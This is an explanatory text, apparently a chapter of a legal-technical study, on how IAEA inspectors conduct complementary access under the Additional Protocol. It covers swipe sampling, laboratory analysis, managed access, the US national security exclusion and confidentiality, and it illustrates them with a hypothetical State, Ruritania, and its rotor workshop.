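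Inspectors can settle a lot just by walking around a location, as they did at the nuclear centre where they used a satellite image. According to the IAEA, the State had recently brought its protocol into force and submitted its first declaration. The centre had a research reactor, a building for producing radioisotopes, and two buildings for treating and storing waste. Inspectors had just verified the reactor's inventory of nuclear material when they gave two hours' notice that they wanted to see the waste buildings.

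The inspectors first walked around the site. From an office in Vienna, the demolished shed and the shadow of the tree could both have looked like undeclared buildings, but the site representative could explain both there. The inspectors then went through the waste buildings with technical staff, radiation protection specialists, security staff and officials, mainly looking.

A demolished building is not always easy to explain. If a three-month-old image showed a shed where inspectors now found bare ground, they would want to know who had demolished it and why. On a site, they could also take soil samples from the spot.

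Inspectors may record in some detail where they have been. One State tells its officials to note every area the inspectors visit and whether they take photographs, samples, radiation readings, physical measurements or GPS readings. IAEA staff can later use a GPS position to match a photograph of a door to a roof on a satellite image.

### Photographs and interviews

Article 6 does not mention photographs, but the IAEA treats them as part of visual observation. A footnote in its guide bases this on the Secretariat's reply to States in Committee 24 that had asked what visual observation covered. The Secretariat said it "might involve the taking of photographs".

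The Secretariat's single remark, qualified by "might", is a weak basis for a right to take photographs. It is still useful evidence, because the Secretariat made it at the January 1997 meetings and the committee, which had until April to exclude cameras, kept the term without adding a ban. The IAEA has since listed photographs in its notices, as it did for the waste buildings at a research reactor, and States have let inspectors take them. A State that refused all photographs would have a weak case, although it can ask to review them for secrets.

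At some visits, the State authority and the operator keep a copy of the image file, while the IAEA takes the original to Vienna or leaves it at the location under IAEA seal. If a dispute later arises over what a photograph shows, each side can check that nobody has altered the file.

Interviews have even less support in the text. Article 6 does not mention them either, and the guide cites no statement from the negotiations to support them. The guide does list interviews with operators among the things inspectors may do, and the notice for the waste buildings included interviewing staff.

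Ruritania could argue that an interview is an "other objective measure", which would need the Board's agreement. The IAEA could answer that nobody can inspect a workshop without talking to the people in it. Rosenthal and colleagues find it unclear whether the Board must approve existing techniques that Article 6 leaves out, so the text does not settle the question. In practice, inspectors can ask questions, but the protocol does not clearly oblige an employee to answer.

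Inspectors can learn things from interviews that they cannot learn from a tour. Two machine operators asked separately how many shifts they worked last winter may give different answers. If a storekeeper cannot explain what half the shelves are for, a second interview is worthwhile. However, Ruritania's officials have the right to accompany the inspectors, and an employee may hesitate to contradict a manager standing next to him.

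Under the comprehensive safeguards agreement, inspectors may not operate a facility themselves or direct its staff to do so, and must ask the operator instead. Article 1 of the protocol applies the agreement's provisions to complementary access wherever they are relevant and compatible. Inspectors who want to see how long a machine takes to form a tube should therefore ask the company to run it.

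### Detectors, counts, records and seals

A handheld radiation detector can show within minutes whether a closed container holds a substantial amount of uranium. Uranium-235 emits gamma rays of a characteristic energy, which many detectors can distinguish from those of a medical source or naturally radioactive stone. However, a few millimetres of lead absorb nearly all of these rays, and the detector will not pick up a few stray particles of uranium on a bench.

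Where the State has declared nuclear material, inspectors can do more. At the shielding company, they could count the containers, weigh some of them and measure the radiation through the walls to confirm that the uranium is depleted. They could also take a small sample of the metal for analysis. The total should match the company's records. If the company bought 30,000 kilograms and has sold shielding that contained 8,500, it should have 21,500 left.

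Those figures may not agree exactly, because the protocol does not require a State to keep detailed nuclear accounts to declare several kinds of material, including large stocks of impure uranium. Poor bookkeeping might explain a gap of 40 kilograms at such a company, but a gap of 4,000 kilograms would be hard to explain that way.

At the workshop, records may be the best evidence inspectors can get. The tubes have never touched uranium, so swipes and detectors may find nothing whether the company makes 200 a year or 2,000. Production logs and shipping papers are more direct evidence of how many it makes. The inspectors' right to demand invoices for steel is less certain, because those are purchasing records. Delivery notes for the same steel fit the term "shipping records" better and contain much the same information.

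An intact seal shows inspectors that nobody has opened a door since they sealed it, but not what is in the room. The IAEA describes a site where a State had declared a building only as "space debris observation". Inspectors gave two hours' notice that they wanted to see it, and learned that it belonged to the space ministry, which ran the equipment remotely from a distant city and sent staff twice a year. The State authority had someone fly in with the key, but he could not arrive within working hours, so the inspectors sealed every possible way in for the night and finished the visit the next day.

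Without the seals, the inspectors would not have known whether anything had left the building overnight. They had the right to use seals only because the building was on a site. Article 6.c, which applies to the workshop, does not list seals. Since the company might move 1,800 tubes there between one day and the next, inspectors would do best to ask Ruritania to agree to a seal on the storeroom door.

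### Who approves a new technique

The phrase "other objective measures" allows the IAEA to use techniques that the negotiators did not list. The guide gives two examples, both for finding out what non-nuclear material is made of. X-ray fluorescence directs X-rays at a surface and identifies the elements in it from the X-rays that come back. Raman spectroscopy identifies chemical compounds from the way they scatter laser light. At the workshop, X-ray fluorescence could show within a minute whether a tube is ordinary steel or an expensive high-strength alloy suitable for a centrifuge.

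The Secretariat wanted to allow any technique that had been shown to be technically feasible, which was already the rule for ordinary inspections. Many States thought this rule too vague for factories and laboratories without nuclear material. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, Algeria, Argentina, Belgium, Egypt, Slovakia and Spain proposed requiring the IAEA and the State to agree on each new measure.

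States gave different reasons. Slovakia worried that unfamiliar equipment might harm health, the environment or property. Algeria, Egypt and Iran argued that States would trust the results only if they knew the technique. Syria and Brazil pointed out that national law might forbid some technologies.

Germany proposed approval by the Board of Governors instead, so that the same measures would apply in every State. The United States opposed this too, because the Board had approved new technologies only twice under the older agreements. Greece did not want to burden the Board with technical details, and New Zealand feared delay. Belgium worried instead that the Board might decide something affecting Belgium in a year when Belgium had no seat.

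The committee adopted Germany's approach for declared locations and added consultations with the State to satisfy Belgium. Germany explained that the Board would approve a technique in general, not each use of it, and that "agreed" meant "reviewed without objection". The State's consent is necessary only at undeclared locations, where the Board has no role. Ruritania could therefore refuse X-ray fluorescence at the warehouse even if the Board had approved it for declared workshops.

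### Taking a swipe sample

Inside a building, environmental samples are usually swipes, which inspectors take with a clean cotton cloth about ten centimetres across.

The sampling cloths come in a clean kit, each with its own plastic bag. Cleanliness is essential because inspectors who were counting reactor fuel that morning could carry a particle of it into the location on a sleeve. Before they begin, inspectors take check samples with cloths from the kit. If those cloths contain uranium, analysts know that the team may have brought it in.

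Next, inspectors choose which surfaces to sample. The IAEA's guide mentions a ventilation grate, the top of a filing cabinet and the walls of a hot cell. Air carries fine dust to a grate from the whole room, and people rarely clean the top of a filing cabinet, so both are better choices than a freshly mopped floor.

Inspectors usually take several swipes from the same spot. One stays at the facility as an archive sample, and some State authorities keep another in case of a dispute. In Committee 24, Algeria proposed that inspectors always take three samples, one for the IAEA, one for the State and one as a control. The Secretariat replied that it already worked this way, and the chairman left such details out of the protocol. Ruritania therefore has good reason to expect a swipe of its own, although the protocol does not require this. Brazil also wanted States to be able to send a representative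 to follow the analysis, but dropped the idea after the Secretariat questioned whether it was feasible.

Two swipes from the same shelf are not identical, and one may pick up the only particle that matters. So if Ruritania's own laboratory finds nothing on its swipe, that does not prove the IAEA's result wrong.

Swipes need a radioactivity check before they leave the location. Inspectors can carry most of those that appear clean back to Vienna themselves. Swipes above the radioactivity limit for ordinary transport need special packaging, which the operator provides, and may need a licensed shipper.

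### What the laboratories do

The IAEA removes the names of the country and location from every swipe before sending it to an outside laboratory. The IAEA lists laboratories in nine countries, including Russia and the United States, and an analyst who doesn't know whether a swipe came from an ally or a rival has less chance to skew the result. The IAEA also includes unidentified control samples of known composition to test whether each laboratory measures correctly.

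The IAEA's *Detecting nuclear material smaller than a pin* describes how the agency processes swipe samples. Staff first screen the swipes for radioactive substances. Information analysts then review the results and assign each sample to at least two laboratories, with specific instructions.

The laboratories use two methods. In bulk analysis, they dissolve the whole swipe, which can take days, and measure the amount and average isotopic composition of the uranium and plutonium it held. Isotopes are forms of an element that differ in mass, and their proportions help show where nuclear material came from. In particle analysis, the laboratories find individual grains on the swipe and measure their isotopes one grain at a time. The IAEA says it typically sends samples out for both methods at once.

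The IAEA analyses particles with a large mass spectrometer that can measure the uranium isotopes in grains about a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) across. The IAEA says the method can identify a single particle 100 times smaller than the width of a hair. A uranium oxide sphere one micrometre across would weigh about six trillionths of a gram. The instrument can only analyse what is on the cloth, so its sensitivity does not help if the inspector wipes the wrong surface.

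This sensitivity also explains why some governments bar swipe sampling at their most secret sites. The *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* says the United States will not allow it at current or former nuclear weapon production sites. The United States can refuse under its national security exclusion, which Ruritania does not have.

Results take far longer than the visit. Bulk analysis takes three to four weeks per sample on average, so swipes taken on 24 March would be unlikely to yield a bulk result before mid-April, even if a laboratory started the next day. Shipping, screening, the second laboratory and the evaluation in Vienna add more time.

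According to *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand*, the number of environmental samples rose from about 300 to 600 a year over a decade, while the number of laboratories grew very little. The network had 25 laboratories in twelve member States, plus those of the European Commission. Processing took a month longer than in 2019, so Goldschmidt's description of an analysis lasting months still seems fair.

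### Why traces last

*Environmental sample analysis*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that uranium particles on swipes can reveal past as well as current activities at a facility. Uranium hardly decays on a human timescale. Uranium-235 has a half-life of 700 million years, and uranium-238 has a longer one. Damp air may change a particle's chemistry, but not the proportions of its isotopes.

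Cleaning removes most of the dust in a room and moves the rest around. Grains a micrometre across can settle where cleaning doesn't reach, such as in cracks, behind pipes and inside ventilation ducts. If someone had secretly used Ruritania's old laboratory and then repainted it, the paint would cover particles on the walls but not those in the ducts. To remove all the particles, a State might have to strip the room to its structure, which inspectors would also notice.

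Because traces last so long, they are also hard to date. A particle found in the laboratory may have been there since the university's declared work decades ago, or only since last month. Inspectors have to work out which from other evidence, such as the age of the bench it was lying on. Clean swipes are even weaker evidence, because it may be that nobody handled uranium there, that people handled it only in sealed containers, or that the inspectors wiped the wrong places.

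### What particles at 3.5 per cent would mean

Suppose Ruritania's accounts show that the university laboratory only ever held natural uranium. Inspectors visit to confirm that the laboratory is decommissioned, and some particles on their swipes contain 3.5 per cent uranium-235.

Natural uranium contains 0.711 per cent uranium-235 by weight, or about 7 grams per kilogram. Uranium at 3.5 per cent contains 35 grams per kilogram, nearly five times as much. (A laboratory may report the same natural uranium as 0.720 per cent, because a mass spectrometer counts atoms.) Uranium ore has almost the same composition everywhere, and ordinary chemistry, such as dissolving or purifying uranium, hardly changes it, so someone, somewhere, must have enriched the uranium in these particles. Many power reactors use fuel at about this level.

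The average for the whole swipe might not have revealed this. If 99 parts of the uranium on the cloth were natural and one part was at 3.5 per cent, bulk analysis would give:

0.99 × 0.711 + 0.01 × 3.5 = 0.739 per cent

That is only slightly above natural uranium, and an analyst might attribute it to something harmless. An average can also mislead in the other direction. A swipe that averages 3.5 per cent could hold uranium of which about 14 per cent is enriched to 20 per cent and the rest is natural. Particle analysis can distinguish these cases because it measures each grain.

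The other particles on the cloth would help inspectors work out where the enrichment took place. An enrichment plant splits its feed into a richer and a poorer stream, so it tends to leave particles at many enrichment levels, including some below 0.711 per cent. If inspectors found such a spread, they would suspect that someone had enriched uranium in or near the room. If every unusual particle was close to 3.5 per cent, someone would more likely have brought in material enriched elsewhere.

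Even then, the IAEA has to exclude several innocent explanations.

| Innocent explanation | How the IAEA could test it |
|---|---|
| The inspectors brought the particles with them | See whether the check samples contain the same uranium |
| A laboratory contaminated or misread the sample | Compare the second laboratory's result, then analyse the archived swipe |
| The university bought second-hand equipment from a fuel plant | See whether the particles are mainly on that equipment, and ask the supplier what the plant handled |
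| Staff carried particles over from the research reactor | Compare them with the reactor's fuel, and look for uranium-236, which forms mainly in reactors |
| The university once had a small enriched sample, such as a calibration standard | Look for the supplier's certificate, and see whether the particles come from one bench |

An explanation for the uranium particles has to be consistent with their isotopic composition and with where they were found. If the reactor has only ever used fresh fuel enriched to 19.75 per cent, dust from that fuel cannot account for particles enriched to 3.5 per cent. If the university says the particles came from a second-hand cabinet, they should be more concentrated on the cabinet than in a room where it never stood.

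The last explanation would clear the university of secret enrichment, but it would also mean that Ruritania's accounts had been wrong. The IAEA would need records to check this explanation, and Article 6.a gives inspectors no right to examine records at a decommissioned laboratory. Ruritania would still have good reason to supply them, because the IAEA must give it a chance to explain before drawing a conclusion, and the question would stay open until the particle was explained.

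### Why sampling comes first at the warehouse

The rule that samples come first results from how negotiators developed the right of access. In its early drafts, the Secretariat asked for entry only to take samples, and Germany then proposed allowing further measures if the results were inconclusive.

This order seems reasonable because a swipe from a private building is a fairly narrow intrusion. It can reveal nuclear material, but not what the owner sells, whom he deals with or how he lives. A tour with a camera could reveal all of these. If the newspaper has the wrong address, a swipe still leaves the trading firm's privacy intact.

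The order in Article 6.d makes little sense for thirty tonnes of uranium concentrate. An inspector could see that many drums, and could probably find them in a few minutes with a detector, but the article requires inspectors to wait first for a laboratory to analyse swipe samples. Someone will check the swipes for radiation before transport, but that does not give inspectors the right to survey the building.

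The same rule affects photographs, because the IAEA bases its right to take them on visual observation. It therefore has no clear right to take any at the warehouse during the first visit. Ruritania might sensibly agree to photographs of the spots the inspectors wipe, because both sides will later want to know exactly where a particle came from.

Samples may not settle the question. If they contain no uranium, the drums may have been well sealed. If they contain traces of natural uranium, the newspaper may have been right, but the traces do not show how much uranium there was or where it is now. In either case, inspectors could return to look around. The protocol does not mention a separate notice for this second stage, but a return weeks later is a new visit, so the usual 24 hours' notice would presumably apply.

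The area open to inspectors is also smaller on the second visit. Article 18.f allows sampling at the warehouse and in its immediate vicinity, but Article 6.d allows observation and detectors only "at that location". Inspectors could therefore take soil from the verge outside the neighbour's yard in March but would have no right to look around the yard in June.

### When inspectors ask for something the notice did not list

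Inspectors may find something the IAEA did not expect when it wrote the notice. For example, the notice for a shed might list only photographs and interviews, but an inspector notices a yellow stain around a floor drain and wants to take a swipe sample.

In one State's procedure, included in the IAEA's guide, officials check that the inspectors' activities match the notice. If the inspectors ask to do more, the IAEA, the operator and the State authority can negotiate the request case by case. In another State, inspectors may ask on the spot to see further rooms and buildings, and they direct these requests to the authority rather than to employees at the location. Both are national practices, and the protocol has no rule on such requests.

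The outcome depends on whether Article 6 allows the activity at that kind of place. Article 6 allows environmental sampling at sites, so Ruritania could insist on a new notice but could not delay the swipe for long. If the inspectors are at the reactor for a routine inspection, the new notice can take effect after two hours. The staff could scrub the drain in that time, but inspectors who already want to know about the stain would be on the site.

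A new notice does not permit an activity that is not on the list. At the workshop, for example, an inspector might ask to seal a crate or take away a finished tube for testing. Article 6.c provides for neither, so the company can refuse, and the inspectors would be limited to photographs, measurements and the production records.

A new notice delays inspectors longer at the workshop than on the site. If the IAEA left swipes off its list and Ruritania refused to allow them at the workshop at 15:00 on Wednesday, a new notice would run until 15:00 on Thursday, and the company would have a night to clean.

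## Managed access to protect sensitive information

The rotor company may be willing to show inspectors its machines, stock and production records, but not how it makes its tube walls so thin. Article 7 of the Additional Protocol lets Ruritania ask for managed access, as long as the agreed limits still let the inspectors achieve the purpose of their visit.

### The three grounds

Article 7.a allows managed access for three reasons:

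- to prevent the spread of proliferation-sensitive information, such as the design of a centrifuge rotor
- to meet safety or physical protection requirements (physical protection means guarding nuclear material and plants against theft and sabotage)
- to protect proprietary or commercially sensitive information, such as a manufacturing method or a customer list.

The company's tooling is both commercially sensitive and proliferation-sensitive, because it would interest competitors and governments that want centrifuges. Even if the company did not mind showing it, Ruritania could still ask for limits, because inspectors come from many countries and may remember what they saw after they go home.

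A State can't invoke Article 7 just because it has classified a document or would find a visit embarrassing. Managed access limits the visit but, as Rosenthal and colleagues point out, does not reduce what the State must declare. Ruritania therefore has to report the scale of the workshop's operations even if the company considers its output a secret.

### Who decides

Only the State can request managed access under Article 7, so a company that wants it must persuade its government to make the request. The IAEA cannot impose it. Germany proposed making managed access mandatory, but the Secretariat did not think it could insist on this.

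Once Ruritania asks for managed access, the IAEA must arrange it with Ruritania but doesn't have to accept the arrangements Ruritania proposes. The Secretariat told Committee 24 that the two sides would make the arrangements jointly and that the IAEA could say whether they were satisfactory and practical.

Ruritania decides which items are sensitive, and the IAEA decides which activities it needs to carry out. The text does not expressly give the IAEA that decision. Greece proposed adding that the activities were those the IAEA "deems necessary", but the chairman thought the words were redundant because this was already generally understood.

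If Ruritania says that the company's storeroom contains commercial secrets, the IAEA can do little to dispute this. It can reply that it still needs to check the storeroom, and the two sides must then find a way to check it that protects the secrets.

Under Article 7.a, managed access arrangements must not prevent the IAEA from doing what is necessary for "credible assurance" that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, including resolving any question about the declaration. Germany objected that nobody can establish the absence of something. The Secretariat answered that it didn't claim to establish absence across a whole country, but that it should be possible to do so at a specific location.

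### Whether the State must give advance warning

Under Article 7.b, a State "may" name the places where managed access may apply when it submits its declaration. The State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* likewise says the United States is not obligated to do this. The IAEA's practical guide is therefore wrong to say that States are "required" to notify the Agency in advance when they anticipate using managed access.

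The negotiating history supports the same reading. An earlier draft required States to name these places "to the extent possible". South Africa had already objected that nobody could keep such information up to date for every building. Belgium, Germany and South Korea wanted to delete the sentence, while the United States and seven other States wanted to keep it. The final text made naming these places optional.

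Ruritania still has to request managed access before relying on it, but it could do so after receiving notice of a visit. The protocol sets no deadline for the request and no procedure for the two sides to agree on arrangements within 24 hours, or within two hours on a site. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that the Subsidiary Arrangements could deal with this. Article 7.c lets the State use managed access before any Subsidiary Arrangements are in force.

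It is still sensible for States to tell the IAEA in advance where they may want managed access. The Secretariat reported that States had found this easy to do during the field trials, and that it had helped to avoid surprises. States only had to name the places, without working out the limits on access. The IAEA also asks States to explain in the declaration why they need managed access.

A firm with highly sensitive information may want managed-access procedures agreed before any visit. Under the *Subsidiary arrangements* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, an American firm with a declared location can ask its government to negotiate these procedures with the IAEA for that location. If Ruritania negotiated similar procedures for the workshop, the company would not have to work out how to protect its information overnight.

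### How governments narrowed the clause

According to Hirsch (2004), in *The IAEA Additional Protocol*, private industry worried that firms might lose confidential business information under the protocol, and that the cost of reports and visits might put them at a disadvantage against competitors in countries that had not accepted it.

The Secretariat left managed access out of its first draft. The comprehensive safeguards agreement already offered some protection, because a State could ask for a special accounting area around a secret step in a process. But this didn't help a factory with no nuclear material to account for, and the Secretariat added a clause on managed access in its second draft.

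Governments then proposed more grounds for using managed access. Germany wanted to protect "classified" information, Mexico "confidential or restricted" information, and Australia information about national security. The Netherlands objected that a State could label whatever it wanted as classified. The United States also warned against a clause that would make everything subject to managed access. It said its arms control inspections with the former Soviet Union had shown that managed access could protect secrets and still provide the necessary assurance.

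Germany was mainly concerned about centrifuges. It argued that its late-1950s agreement with the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands to keep centrifuge technology classified was one of the most effective non-proliferation measures ever. A safeguards visit that spread this technology would defeat its own purpose. Germany also cited site maps that nobody may take off the premises, and Australia cited regions of tension where guards take stricter precautions than elsewhere.

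By January 1997, Australia had come to oppose the phrase "national security", because States could interpret it differently. It proposed naming the specific dangers instead, and the committee adopted almost the same list. Germany got protection for centrifuge technology without a general exception for classified information. The absence of that exception was good for the IAEA, because a State hiding a weapons programme would classify it.

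### The techniques and what they cost

The IAEA gives the example of a fixed route through a site, which can keep inspectors away from high radiation or secret equipment. The *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* summarises a longer list of possible measures that the United States and the IAEA agreed on for visits in the United States. The list includes covering equipment, logging off computers and, in exceptional cases, admitting only individual inspectors to part of a location. Operators can also stop their machines during a visit.

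| Technique | What inspectors lose | How they can make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed route | Any view of rooms off the route | Compare the rooms they have seen with the floor plan and ask about the gaps |
| Covers over equipment | The means to identify what is underneath | Measure the outline, or ask the operator to uncover a harmless part |
| Computers logged off and displays turned off | Settings, output figures and running hours | Ask to see one page, such as the hour counter |
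| Machines stopped | Evidence of what the machines make and how fast | Time a run from behind a screen |
| Sensitive papers removed from offices | Documents they might have noticed by chance | Ask for the specific records that Article 6 allows |
| Instruments and samples restricted to the purpose of the visit | Evidence of something they did not come to check | Explain how each sample serves the purpose |
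| Only one inspector admitted | A second witness and a second person's expertise | Send the specialist, who writes down the findings before leaving |

How much each technique hinders inspectors depends on why they have come. Covering a machine's control panel hardly hinders them if they only want to count machines, but covering the whole machine may make it impossible to tell what it is.

### Reviewing photographs

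Photographs are harder to manage because they can reveal more than the photographer noticed. A picture of a row of machines may also show a drawing on the wall behind them. At one location that the IAEA describes, security staff escorted the inspectors and helped them take the pictures they needed without including sensitive objects. Both sides then reviewed the pictures together so the security staff could confirm that none posed a risk.

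If security staff object to a picture of a row of machines, the inspectors can retake it from another angle or after covering any sensitive drawing in view. Deleting the picture without a replacement is the worst outcome for the IAEA, because it may have been the evidence the inspectors came for. When security staff review the pictures, the operator also learns what interested the inspectors.

If the original images stay at the location under IAEA seal, analysts in Vienna can't compare them with satellite images or show them to a specialist who was not on the visit. If a new question comes up six months later, someone has to travel back to the location to look at the images again.

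Goldschmidt quotes an IAEA report from November 2004 on similar problems in Iran, which had restricted inspectors' use of their own cameras and the removal of photographs to Vienna. The IAEA also wanted to record its meetings in Iran, but Iran would only make copies of its own tapes, which stayed in the country under IAEA seal. The IAEA reported that these restrictions had made it harder to analyse the meetings accurately at its headquarters.

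### Managed access at the rotor workshop

Suppose the company explains that it could make the 2,000 tubes in its catalogue by adding a second shift, but this does not settle the question, so inspectors visit the workshop. The company also makes hydraulic cylinders on the same machines, and it wants to keep its tooling, machine settings and customers' names confidential.

The inspectors need to know how many tubes the company makes. They don't need to know how it makes them, so the two sides can agree on the following:

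- The company covers the tooling and control panels, but lets inspectors walk through every room and count the machines.
- It makes one tube and one cylinder behind a screen while an inspector times each run.
- It replaces customers' names in the production and shipping records with codes, using the same code for the same customer throughout.
- Inspectors may photograph the machines from agreed positions, and both sides review the pictures before the inspectors leave.

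Say the inspectors count two machines, and a tube takes four hours. One shift of eight hours a day for 250 days gives each machine 2,000 hours a year. The company could therefore make:

2 machines × 2,000 hours ÷ 4 hours per tube = 1,000 tubes a year

A second shift would double this to 2,000, which agrees with the company's explanation. But the company could still have made more than 200 tubes on one shift, so the inspectors also need the records. Suppose these show that the machines ran for 3,000 hours last year. The 200 declared tubes account for 800 of those hours, leaving 2,200 for the cylinders. If a cylinder takes two hours and the company shipped 1,100, the hours match.

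If it shipped only 500 cylinders, they would account for 1,000 hours and leave 1,200 unexplained, which is enough time for 300 more tubes. The inspectors could find this discrepancy without seeing any machine settings or customer names.

### Changing the case until the visit fails

Suppose the company also closes its storeroom, which contains 60 sealed crates, and says they all hold cylinders with a secret design. If the company had made 1,800 undeclared tubes and packed 100 to a crate, 18 of the crates would contain tubes.

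The company could protect most of its designs by opening only a few crates, as long as the inspectors choose which ones at random. If they choose five, the probability that they miss all 18 crates of tubes is:

(42 × 41 × 40 × 39 × 38) ÷ (60 × 59 × 58 × 57 × 56) ≈ 0.16

The inspectors would therefore find tubes about 84 per cent of the time if they opened five crates, and about 98 per cent of the time if they opened ten. If the company chose the crates, it could open five that held cylinders, and the inspectors would learn almost nothing.

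The case is harder if the company has a locked back room that it says holds the prototype of a new product. The room is big enough for two more machines, enough to make another 1,000 tubes a year on a single shift. The inspectors might agree to have just one of them look in from the doorway, with a sheet over the prototype, because that inspector could still tell one small prototype from two large machines.

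If the company refuses even that, the inspectors can't tell whether the locked room holds a prototype or two machines. The shipping records wouldn't help much, since a company hiding machines would probably keep their output out of its records. Managed access would then have defeated the purpose of the visit, even if the prototype is real and extremely valuable.

### A test for excessive limits

The protocol doesn't define "credible assurance", but the workshop suggests a way to judge it. What inspectors see gives them assurance only if they would probably have seen something different had the declaration been false. The test is therefore whether, under the proposed limits, inspectors would probably find out if the State had lied about what they came to check. If they wouldn't, and nothing else would give them the missing evidence, the limits are excessive.

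The test should cover all the limits together. If the company only stops its machines, inspectors can still estimate output from the records and the stock. If it only withholds its records, they can time the machines and open crates. If it does both and closes the storeroom, inspectors will leave without any useful evidence about output, even though each limit may have a good reason.

The test does not depend on whether a company's secret is genuine, since the limits it asks for may be excessive or harmless either way. This suits Article 7, which lets the State decide what is sensitive. The test's main weakness is the word "probably". The protocol does not specify whether an 84 per cent chance of finding the tubes is enough, so the IAEA has to decide.

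Two visits in Iran show how this might work, although neither was a dispute over Article 7. In February 2003, before Iran had signed its protocol, the IAEA asked to see a workshop at the Kalaye Electric Company, where open sources suggested that Iran was working on enrichment. According to Goldschmidt, Iran first refused, then in March let inspectors into part of the location but not into one of the workshop buildings. Iran said the building was used for storage and no keys were available.

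The March visit fails the test because inspectors could not have noticed enrichment work in a building they weren't allowed to enter. A limit on access can also do lasting damage even if both sides later lift it. Inspectors got full access in May but could not take environmental samples until August, by which time Iran had considerably modified the premises.

At the Parchin military site, the IAEA had identified four areas of potential interest. Iran let it select one and asked it to keep the number of buildings to a minimum, and the IAEA selected five buildings. Because the IAEA chose the area, Iran could not pick an empty one for the inspectors. But if only one area had contained something to find, and the IAEA could not tell which, its chance of choosing that area would have been one in four.

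### The United States national security exclusion

Article 1.b of the US protocol lets the United States deny inspectors access to activities of direct national security significance and to places and information associated with those activities.

| | Managed access under Article 7 | US national security exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Proliferation-sensitive information, safety or physical protection, commercial secrets | Direct national security significance |
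| Who decides | The State decides what is sensitive, and the IAEA decides what it needs to do | The United States alone |
| Strongest effect | Limits on what inspectors see or record | No visit, and no mention of the place in the declaration |
| Must inspectors still be able to reach credible assurance? | Yes | No |

Managed access for national security reasons under Article 1.c is a middle course. It is useful at an installation with both civil and secret work, where inspectors could see the civil part.

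The exclusion should take effect mostly before any visit. The United States told the IAEA that it would declare only activities to which it could give inspectors enough access, managed if necessary, to verify the declaration. This should prevent most disputes when inspectors arrive, but the IAEA may never learn what the United States left out.

The best argument for the exclusion is that the United States has nuclear weapons lawfully. Inspectors visit non-nuclear-weapon States to check that they have no secret weapons programme, but there would be no point in checking this in the United States. An inspector who saw American weapons work might also learn something that would help another country build a bomb. In the foreword to the model protocol, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), the Board of Governors left each nuclear-weapon State to identify the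 measures it would accept, provided they were consistent with its obligation under Article I of the NPT not to help other States acquire nuclear weapons.

There was also a diplomatic argument for the American exclusion. According to Hirsch, Belgium, Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain resisted a stronger protocol during the negotiations because it would not apply to the United States. President Clinton broke the deadlock by promising to apply the new measures as fully as American obligations under the NPT allowed. The United States had made clear that it would accept them only with an exclusion, so the other States could have partial American participation or none.

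The main objection is that nobody can check how the United States uses the exclusion. In a 2002 letter to the IAEA, the American ambassador called it a "unilateral prerogative" that was not open to challenge or review, and said his government would make "full and repeated use" of it and of managed access for national security. Linton Brooks, who ran the US National Nuclear Security Administration, told Congress that the exclusion was "not a national inconvenience exception", but only American officials can enforce that distinction.

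The US Senate was more worried about too much access than too little. Hirsch reports that the Senate required regulations on the national security exclusion, assessments of vulnerable sites and counterintelligence training. Before adding a location to the declaration, the President must certify that the addition will not harm national security, and Congress then has 60 days to block it. To remove a location for national security reasons, the President only has to report the removal.

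This exclusion weakens the American claim to share the burden with other countries' industries. The older US safeguards agreement has a similar exclusion, and Hirsch counts only 18 IAEA inspections under it between 1980 and 2004, although more than 250 facilities were eligible. The United States requested all of those since 1993. A German manufacturer could reasonably doubt that its American competitors would be inspected often.

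The national security exclusion is defensible for the United States because the IAEA loses little by not seeing weapons work that everyone knows exists. The same exclusion would make the protocol almost worthless in a state without nuclear weapons, because the government could keep inspectors out of a secret enrichment plant by declaring it a matter of national security.

### Protecting what the IAEA takes away

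Some commercial secrets are also the evidence that inspectors need. A company may not want its competitors to know how many tubes it makes, but it can't hide that number from inspectors who need to find it out. Once they have the information, the company has to rely on Article 15, which requires the IAEA to protect commercial secrets from disclosure.

Under this article, the IAEA must maintain a "stringent regime" to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets and other confidential information. The regime must include rules for handling the information, conditions of staff employment, and procedures for actual or alleged breaches. The Board approves the regime and reviews it periodically. It covers everything the IAEA learns, including from ordinary inspections, because Germany, Iran, the United States and others opposed limiting it to the new protocol.

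Many States had wanted more detail. Japan pointed to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has an annex on confidentiality, and also proposed annual reports to the Board. Spain wanted the protocol to set out the IAEA's responsibility for a leak. South Korea proposed an independent commission of a few States to monitor the system. The Secretariat replied that practical security measures need constant updating and so should not be fixed in the protocol. The final text therefore leaves the details to the IAEA and its Board.

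The Secretariat had a good point about practical measures, since rules written for the filing cabinets and computers of 1997 would be badly out of date by now. That point is a weaker answer to Spain and South Korea, because rules on responsibility for leaks and independent oversight would not date in the same way. Under Article 15, the Board that supervises the IAEA also approves its confidentiality rules, and the article does not promise compensation to an affected company.

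The IAEA can discipline an inspector who sells a secret, but Brazil pointed out that it would be hard to prosecute one who had already left the agency. Germany proposed that every member State treat a breach by an IAEA employee as a violation of its own secrecy laws. National courts could then have punished former employees, but the committee did not include the proposal in the protocol.

Rosenthal and colleagues wrote in 2010 that they knew of no case in which the IAEA had violated its older duty to protect confidential information. This offers some reassurance, but a company might never find out that its secret method had leaked, because a competitor who obtained it would have good reason to keep quiet.

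Even a severe punishment for a leak would not make the method secret again. The company therefore has good reason to cover its tooling, even if the IAEA protects its files well, because the inspectors do not need to see it. But the company has to accept the risk that its production figures will leak, because the inspectors need them to answer their question.

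## What follows a visit, a delay or a refusal

When the inspectors have finished at the rotor workshop, they hold a closing meeting with the company and Ruritania's officials. The inspectors leave with photographs, samples and notes, but do not say whether the company passed. The IAEA must later tell Ruritania in writing what the inspectors did and what it concluded. If the inspectors never got in, the IAEA has to work out whether Ruritania was slow, unable or unwilling to give them access.

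### The closing meeting

At the meeting, inspectors can summarise their work, list the samples they took and mention anything that still puzzles them. The operator can then clear up simple points before the inspectors leave. If the storeroom held twelve more tubes than were on the stock list because the extras are rejects waiting for scrap, the operator can fetch the reject log in five minutes. Clearing up the same point a week later might take an exchange of letters.

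The IAEA's practical guide describes how one State closes a visit. Staff collect the numbered documents they handed out that morning. Each document either stays with the company or is recorded as officially released to the inspectors. The operator reviews the photographs for commercial secrets. Those at the meeting then assign someone to handle each unanswered request.

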